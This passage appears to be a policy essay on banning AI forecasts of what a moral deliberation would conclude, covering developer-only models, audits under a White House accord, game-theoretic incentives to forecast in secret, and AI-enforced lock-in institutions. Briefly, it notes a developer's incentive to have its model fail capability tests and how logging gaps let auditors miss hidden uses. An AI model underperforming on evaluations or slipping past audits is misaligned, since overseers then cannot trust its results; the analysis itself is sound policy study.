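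A model trained on drastically reduced data might forecast a modern assembly badly, but it can still learn a good deal about how people make moral judgements. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes research with a model trained only on English text published before 1930, so it has no information about the Second World War or the civil rights movement. The researchers asked it 12 moral questions from later opinion surveys and obtained coherent verdicts with reasons. They discarded incoherent answers, so the selected ones don't show how often it failed.

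A developer could take the narrower step of removing text about particular populations. Ziems and colleagues found that models' general ability explained 60 percent of the variation in how well they simulated Canadians, but only 6 percent for Pakistanis, who appear much less often in the training data. This suggests that a generally capable model can still understand some groups poorly. But filtering by population would leave forecasts possible for some blocs and not others, and the filtered blocs would also get a worse assistant.

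An AI that helps people reflect needs the knowledge that a filter would remove. It can't explain an argument well without anticipating which step a listener will find hard, or warn delegates that a briefing is slanted without anticipating how they will read it. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, drafts statements that people with opposed views can all accept, partly by predicting how each participant would rank several drafts. Without those predictions, it would have no good way to choose between the drafts. An AI with no understanding of human judgement could not mediate, though it could still look up facts and check arithmetic for an assembly.

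### Forecasts that nobody states

An AI that obeys a ban by never stating a forecast will still rely on predictions whenever it plans around people. Suppose the choosers ask it to draw up a timetable for an assembly. A good timetable leaves more time for subjects delegates are likely to disagree on, so the AI has to predict which subjects those are. Someone who studied the timetable could work out part of the prediction.

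Advice about which procedure to choose reveals more, even when the AI adviser doesn't state the forecast behind its recommendation. Suppose procedure P favours one of two blocs and procedure Q favours the other. Bloc A's adviser can tell which is which 80 percent of the time, and always recommends the one it thinks favours A. If it recommends P, bloc B learns as much as it would from a published forecast that P has an 80 percent chance of favouring A. In the earlier example, a bloc would sign only if it had at least a 29 percent chance of being favoured. B now has only a 20 percent chance under P, so it would refuse to sign.

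The recommendation does less damage if the adviser often has other reasons for it. Suppose that half the time the adviser chooses on grounds unrelated to the verdict, such as cost or speed. A's chance of being favoured by the recommended procedure is then

*0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65 percent*,

and B's is 35 percent, which is still enough for B to sign. A ban that covered recommendations as well as stated forecasts would protect the agreement more fully. It would also deprive the choosers of useful advice about which procedures are slow, expensive or easy to rig.

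### Declining and being unable

A model may have the knowledge and skill to make a forecast but refuse because its developer trained it to. Customers get no forecast from it, just as they would get none from a model that lacked the ability. But someone who steals the model may be able to get forecasts from it, and the developer can get them by keeping a private version that does not refuse. A ban that relies on refusals therefore depends on how well the developer controls every copy.

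Outsiders can recognise an open refusal, but they often cannot tell why a model has given a poor answer. Pi and colleagues tested a small Llama model, made by Meta, that scored only 45 percent on Chinese groups even when given the groups' past answers and relevant news. They found that it had sometimes replied that it could not answer the question. After training on earlier rounds of the survey, it scored 77 percent. The scores alone don't show whether it had learned something new, stopped refusing, or both.

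A model can also fail one kind of test for an answer and pass another. When Jang and colleagues asked their six models directly, all of them correctly answered that the Korean panel had recommended finishing the reactors. Yet the panels that the same models simulated all opposed finishing them. An inspector who looked only at the simulations would have concluded that the models couldn't give the real verdict. The direct answers relied on recall of a published result, but a model's ability to forecast could be just as uneven.

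How well a model forecasts also depends on the software around it. Cassi AI's system, which leads the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems like this. So even if a regulator tested a model on its own and certified it as unable to forecast, a product that another company built with it might still be able to.

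For moral verdicts, a regulator would also need something to test the model on. It could hold real assemblies on minor questions, keep their conclusions secret and ask the model to predict them. If the model's predictions were no more accurate than assuming that the delegates would keep their opening opinions, it probably could not forecast a much longer reflection. But that inference holds only if the model performed as well as it could, and a developer that wanted to keep selling it under a ban would prefer it to fail.

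## Secret forecasts by developers and whether a ban would last

An AI company could make a forbidden forecast by running its own model on its own computers, so no outside provider could refuse the request. If a ban stopped everyone else, a few companies might be the only ones able to predict which procedure would favour whom.

### Models that only developers can use

AI companies regularly work with models that their customers cannot use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. In August of that year, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it. The company believed that Astra, with the right tools,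 could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Other companies also have internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study. Anthropic and OpenAI also used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

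A model that is better at hacking or mathematics may be no better at predicting what an assembly would conclude, and today's models do this badly. But a developer also has a private version of its model that doesn't refuse forbidden requests, and it stores conversations in which customers argue about religion, abortion and eating meat. If its privacy rules allowed, it could use those conversations to model the customers. One curious employee might even make the forecast alone, since a small-scale forecast takes less than a day on a single chip.

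### What outside auditors would see

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an outside auditor should each assess these controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports. The accord is not legally binding. The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

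The choosers could learn from such an audit how capable a company's unreleased models are, whether the company records what its staff do with them, and who can use a version that does not refuse requests. But the accord does not list moral forecasts among the risks it names, so an auditor checking whether a model helps people make nerve gas would have no reason to read an employee's simulations of a religious debate.

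The companies can also limit what auditors examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not say who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to test only a few of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells audits, so she would gain from stricter rules, but a bloc that distrusted a developer would also want these points settled.

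Auditors would see more if they worked inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. It also recommends that they examine how companies monitor their own AI agents and what those agents are allowed to do. If an agent ran a forbidden forecast, an evaluator might find it in the monitoring records. GovAI recommends continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter, but a bloc could make a forecast and get a procedure signed within one quarter.

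OpenAI has begun a more limited programme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with four organisations, including METR, to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. One of them will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord. If he is right, a company can meet the accord's requirements without letting anyone look for a secret forecast.

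Even an auditor looking for a secret forecast might miss it. Suppose a developer's staff simulate 10,000 deliberations that look like market research, the company logs each separately, and an auditor reads one log in every thousand. The auditor will probably read about ten logs. If the auditor has a 1 percent chance of recognising each one as part of a forbidden forecast, the chance of catching the developer is about 10 percent. If staff can switch off the logging, the chance is close to zero.

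Blocs might also hear about a discovery too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI has proposed for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That delay makes sense for a security flaw, but if assessors find that a developer knows the likely verdict, the other blocs need to hear it before they sign.

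### The temptation to look

In the earlier example, blocs A and B each expect 55 if they choose a procedure without forecasting its result, and 40 if they fail to agree. Now suppose A secretly makes a forecast, learns that P favours it, and proposes P. B believes nobody has made a forecast, so it accepts, and A gets 90 while B gets 20. If both make forecasts, each refuses the procedure that favours the other.

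| | B does not look | B looks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not look | A gets 55, B gets 55 | A gets 20, B gets 90 |
| A looks | A gets 90, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Whatever B does, A does better by looking. A gets 90 instead of 55 if B does not look, and 40 instead of 20 if B does. B faces the same payoffs, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which two self-interested blocs will both look and get 40 each, although each would get 55 if neither looked.

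A gains 35 by looking while B abstains, so the probability of catching A multiplied by the penalty must exceed 35 to deter it. If an auditor has a 10 percent chance of catching A, the penalty must be more than 350, nearly four times what A gets by winning. Cancelling the agreement would reduce A's payoff by only 50, from 90 to 40, so cancellation alone would deter A only if the chance of detection were above 70 percent.

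With a moderate penalty, one bloc might still forecast in secret. Suppose the expected penalty is 25. If B abstains, A still gains 10 by looking. But if B looks, A gets 15 by looking too and 20 by abstaining, so A prefers to abstain. Each bloc would then want to be the only one that looks, and a bloc allied with a leading developer would have the best chance of doing so.

Someone also has to be able to impose the penalty on the winner. A court can fine a company, but if the procedure's verdict gives A control of the government, A may appoint the judges. A powerful state might not accept the court's authority.

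### When suspicion is enough

B may refuse an honest proposal because it cannot tell whether A has looked. Let *q* be the probability that B gives to A having made an accurate forecast. If A has not looked, its proposal of P tells B nothing, and B expects 55. If A has looked, B gets 20. B therefore accepts only if

*55(1 − q) + 20q ≥ 40*,

which requires *q* to be no more than 3/7, or about 43 percent. Above that, B refuses even if A is innocent. A cannot easily clear itself, because it can show B a thousand computers on which nobody has run a forecast without proving that there isn't another one.

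Without enforcement, suspicion alone could cause an agreement between developers A and B to fail, even if neither had made a forecast. Each knows that the other would gain by secretly making one, so each has good reason to suspect the other.

Suspicion does less harm when forecasts are poor. If A's forecast identifies the procedure that favours it only 80 percent of the time, A expects 76 from looking, so its gain falls from 35 to 21. B expects 34 if A has looked, and will accept A's proposal if *q* is at most 5/7, or about 71 percent. Since current simulations of assemblies are unreliable, B would have little reason to refuse today. But B sees only the public models, and would have to guess how much better A's private ones are.

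Insurers face a similar problem, called adverse selection, when customers know the results of their genetic tests and the insurers do not. Suppose 10 in 100 people carry a gene that gives them a 60 percent chance of needing long-term care, while everyone else has a 10 percent chance. A policy that pays $100,000 then costs the insurer an average of $15,000 per customer. If nobody has taken a test, everyone has a 15 percent risk as far as anyone knows, and may be willing to pay that price. If everyone has secretly taken one, the 90 people without the gene know the policy is worth only $10,000 to them on average, and many will not buy it. The insurer is left mainly with carriers, who cost it an average of $60,000 each, so it has to raise its price, which drives away more of the people without the gene.

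There is some evidence that people act on this kind of private knowledge. In "Genetic Adverse Selection" (2010), Emily Oster and colleagues found that Americans with the gene for Huntington's disease were up to five times as likely as other people to have long-term care insurance. The insurance market survived because the disease is rare.

If B is suspicious, it might also accept P if A compensated it enough for the risk that A had looked. B needs at least *35q − 15*. An honest A expects 55 from the agreement and 40 without it, so it will give at most 15. The two can therefore still agree if *q* is at most 6/7, or about 86 percent. Above that level, an honest A would refuse, just as healthy customers are the first to leave an insurer, while an A that has looked would be willing to give more. This assumes that A has something to offer that B values.

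British insurers have agreed not to ask for the results of predictive genetic tests, except for Huntington's disease when someone wants more than £500,000 of life insurance. They accept small losses from secret knowledge but insist on disclosure when the stakes are high. The choosers could hardly tolerate secret forecasts in the same way, because choosing a reflection procedure would be among the largest decisions anyone had made. Insurers can also ask to see a test result, whereas B would be asking A to prove that no forecast exists.

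### Good news is hard to keep secret

A bloc may want to publish a forecast that a reflection procedure would vindicate its values. Undecided people may prefer the values they would hold after reflection, so the forecast could win the bloc supporters.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why secrets of this kind tend to come out. In their argument, each seller knows the quality of their own goods, on a scale from 0 to 100. Sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check what they say. At first, buyers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, about 50, so every seller above 50 gains by revealing the truth. Buyers then conclude that the remaining silent sellers average about 25, so those above 25 speak up too. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to speak.

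Suppose several blocs are known to have forecasts of how likely a long reflection is to vindicate them. The blocs with the best prospects publish theirs, and uncommitted delegates begin to distrust the blocs that have not. Blocs with middling prospects then publish too, to avoid looking worse than they are. A rule that let blocs make forecasts and only asked them not to publish them would therefore probably fail.

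Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some secrets survive if the audience is unsure whether anyone has the information. A bloc with a bad forecast can then pass for one that never looked. Let *h* be the probability that a bloc has a forecast, and assume that every chance of vindication from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Blocs publish anything above some level *t* and hide the rest. A silent bloc either has no forecast, in which case its chance averages one half, or is hiding a number below *t*, which averages *t/2*. At the level where a bloc is indifferent between publishing and staying silent,

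*t = [(1 − h)/2 + ht²/2] / [(1 − h) + ht]*,

and the solution is *t = √(1 − h) / (1 + √(1 − h))*.

| Chance that a bloc has a forecast | Forecasts it publishes |
|---|---|
| 10% | Above 49% |
| 50% | Above 41% |
| 75% | Above 33% |
| 99% | Above 9% |
| 100% | All |

A ban on producing forecasts helps keep them secret even when some people break it, because delegates who stay silent may simply not have a forecast. This protection weakens as more people break the ban. Even when forecasts are rare, the blocs with the most favorable ones still want to publish them.

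Under a ban, a bloc that publishes a forecast also reveals that it made one. This should discourage open publication, though a bloc could still leak its forecast anonymously. The theory also assumes that the audience can verify what it is told. Delegates could check that a published program produces a certain number, but not that a reflection lasting decades would end that way. A bloc with no forecast could therefore invent one. If delegates came to distrust all leaked forecasts, both real and invented ones would do less damage.

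### A choice that happens once

People often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that after each negotiation there is a probability *d* of another just like it. A bloc that secretly looks gains 35 now. If the other bloc finds out afterwards and never trusts it again, each gets 40 instead of 55 in every later negotiation, a loss of 15 each time. The expected number of later negotiations is *d/(1 − d)*, so looking is a bad idea if

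*15d/(1 − d) > 35*,

which requires *d* to be more than 70 percent. But the choosers may pick a reflection procedure once, and its verdict may be irreversible. They will still trade and make treaties with one another, but nothing B could withhold in a trade deal is likely to matter as much to A as the long-term future.

Dividing the decision into parts could deter cheating, because a bloc caught early would suffer for it in later parts. An assembly might first settle how to treat animals, then how to treat digital minds, and only much later what to do with other star systems, with a new procedure for each. But everyone can see which part comes last, and nobody will be able to punish cheating there. If the last part is the most important, a patient bloc may behave well until it arrives and then cheat.

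A leak would be permanent, unlike many breaches of other agreements. Inspectors can watch a forbidden missile being destroyed, but they can't make delegates forget reading that P favours A. The choosers might restore some ignorance by changing the procedure, for instance by drawing new delegates by lot, but this works only if the verdict depends heavily on who the delegates are. If the forecast shows that almost any assembly would favour A, a new draw won't restore ignorance, and B may want to abandon assemblies altogether.

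### How long people would have to stay ignorant

If a ban ended once the choosers had picked a procedure, they could forecast the verdict while the procedure was running. Suppose B then learned that it would lose. B would expect 20 from staying, so it would leave if it could still get 40 on its own. To keep B in, the others would have to penalize leaving by more than 20 or extend the ban until the verdict.

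The ban might be bearable if AI completed the reflection in a few years. If people debated for a century, probably none of the adults who agreed to the ban would live to see it end. Their grandchildren would have to obey a ban they had no say in, and they would probably have much better computers. Secrets are also harder to keep for longer periods. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that a credible forecast leaks, the chance of avoiding a leak is 94 percent over three years, 36 percent over fifty and 13 percent over a hundred.

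Even without AI, people would gradually work out the verdict of a public reflection by reading the debates and noticing which arguments were gaining support. By the final decade, a bloc that was going to lose would probably know it.

This has an awkward consequence if blocs can leave freely. In the earlier example, a bloc stays only while it thinks it has at least a 2/7 chance of winning. Suppose B starts at one half, news arrives gradually, and the verdict will favour either A or B. If B's estimates are sound, they must average out to where they began. Let *r* be the chance that B's prospects fall to 2/7 at some point. If they never do, B eventually wins, so

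*r × 2/7 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1/2*,

and *r* is 70 percent. The same is true of A. One of them must lose in the end, so at least one is certain to reach the point of wanting to leave before the verdict arrives. In two out of seven cases, a bloc that left at that point would have gone on to win.

A ban on AI forecasts can therefore get blocs to sign, but they would need another reason to stay in a long and open reflection. They might have come to respect the procedure, as some participants in the veil-of-ignorance experiments kept a fair principle after learning that it no longer suited them. Or they might stay because leaving would harm them too much, which is easier to arrange than respect but more troubling.

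### An independent keeper

The choosers could appoint a small body, like a clinical trial's monitoring board, to make the only authorised forecast. It would run the one-bit screen and then delete the details of the forecast.

The keeper would need the best models available, or a developer with a better one could forecast more accurately. METR's pilot suggests that companies will sometimes give outsiders access to such models. METR also stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in its report. The keeper could publish a similar statement about what the developers had withheld. Its staff would need rules on conflicts of interest and a cooling-off period after leaving, during which they could not work for any bloc. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors cover both.

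But the keeper does not stop A from making its own forecast, although a developer could no longer use checking for catastrophes as an excuse. Bribing one of the keeper's staff might also be easier than building a good forecaster. Auditors' methods may lag behind too, a problem Krywko warns of for AI audits in general in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* A keeper that certified in January that no model could forecast a verdict might be wrong by June.

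### Publishing everything

If the choosers cannot stop secret forecasts, they could publish a forecast for everybody. A and its allies in the AI industry would then lose their advantage. In the two-bloc example, both blocs would get 40 unless they could arrange a payment or a lottery.

Whether B should prefer publication to a ban depends on how much it suspects A. If B signs a ban that A might break, it expects *55 − 35q*. Publication gives it 40, so B does better under the ban only while *q* is below 3/7. Above that level, B would refuse to sign. Publication therefore suits a world in which developers are well ahead and nobody trusts the auditors. It also permanently ends the choosers' ignorance of the forecast, so they would be wise to try other remedies first. They could prepare for publication by agreeing in advance that if anyone proves a secret forecast exists, everyone will see it.

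### Lots and early commitment

Choosing the procedure by lottery makes a secret forecast much less useful. If the blocs have already agreed on a list containing only P and Q, A expects 55 from the draw whether or not it has made a forecast. A could still cheat while the blocs write the list, for example by getting two versions of P onto it beside one of Q. It would then have a two-thirds chance of winning and expect about 67, a gain of 12 instead of 35. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about 117 instead of 350 to deter this. That penalty is still large, but a lottery is one of the few remedies that reduce the temptation to cheat without requiring anyone to search a data centre.

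The choosers could also commit early, while forecasts are still too inaccurate to be worth stealing. This would shorten the ban and require little surveillance, but it might bind everyone to a bad procedure before an accurate warning of catastrophe was available. Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether it was still early. If a bloc allied with a leading developer suddenly pressed everyone to sign within days, the others might reasonably wonder whether it had secretly obtained an accurate forecast.

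### Institutions that nobody can leave

AI might eventually be able to hold the blocs to an agreement for as long as a reflection lasted. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI systems able to do any human job would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursued a goal for millions of years. These institutions could store a detailed description of the goal in many places and correct copying errors. They could guard against gradual changes in their values by consulting fresh copies of the original AI on difficult questions and by having many slightly different systems vote. Voting greatly reduces random errors, but not mistakes that all the systems share. If three independent systems are each wrong 5 percent of the time, a majority is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time.

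Such an institution could enforce the promise to accept a procedure's verdict, so B's alternative to losing would no longer be worth 40. But it would need overwhelming power. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a scenario in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It might watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. If blocs could agree to create such an institution, they might also be able to agree on a reflection procedure without much help.

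Stability also conflicts with reflection. An institution could protect its original values by forbidding any reasoning that might change them, at the extreme "halting progress in philosophy". One built to protect a moral reflection would have to let people change their minds about almost everything except the rules of the reflection, and they might reasonably come to think that the rules were wrong too. The institution would then have to decide whether its founders would have accepted the change. Enforcing the ban might therefore require forecasting human judgement, which is what the ban prohibits. One method that *AGI and Lock-in* suggests is to preserve human minds digitally and ask them what they think about new choices.

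A mistake in the founding agreement could also become permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that no one yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. An escape clause for verdicts that are catastrophic for everyone would reduce the danger, but only if the institution recognised the catastrophe.

Weaker enforcement would also require a great deal of surveillance. Bostrom and colleagues consider a technology that could destroy humanity and that anyone could build cheaply once it was invented. They think stopping it might take extreme and novel forms of global agreement and monitoring. Moral forecasts could become about as easy to make, but they do far less harm. Many people who would let inspectors search their computers for a doomsday device would object to a search for opinion models.

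### Whether people may agree not to know

The choice of a reflection procedure could affect everyone who ever lives, and many people would say that nobody has the right to hide its likely result from them. Citizens can't hold a procedure's designers to account without seeing where the procedure leads. Officials have often used secrecy to protect themselves, so people should be wary when somebody proposes it for the public good.

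The best reply is that people can openly choose not to know. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999) that a democracy may keep some things secret if citizens can publicly debate and decide what to keep secret and why. Voters accept secret ballots, and companies bidding for a public contract accept that nobody will open the bids before the deadline. The choosers could likewise debate a ban on forecasts in public, publish its exact terms and vote on it.

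Immanuel Kant proposed a related test in 1795, under which a plan that affects other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. A's secret forecast fails this test because B would refuse to sign if it knew about the forecast. A ban on forecasts works just as well when everyone knows about it, so it passes. This is a good reason to distinguish a ban that applies to everyone from a situation in which a developer makes forecasts and the public is not allowed to.

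Open consent is a limited justification, and it is most convincing for a ban on producing forecasts, because nobody then has a result to hide. If a keeper or a company holds a sealed forecast, people have to trust the holder not to use it, and they consented only to ignorance that everyone shared. A majority vote would also bind those who wanted to know, including small religious groups who feared that any procedure would go against them. Those groups could fairly ask for some guaranteed protection whatever the verdict.

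People born later would not have consented to the ban. The choosers could let each generation vote on whether to keep it, but a bloc that thought the reflection would favor its views could use each vote to campaign for publishing the forecasts. If the bloc won the vote, everyone else would learn the forecasts too.
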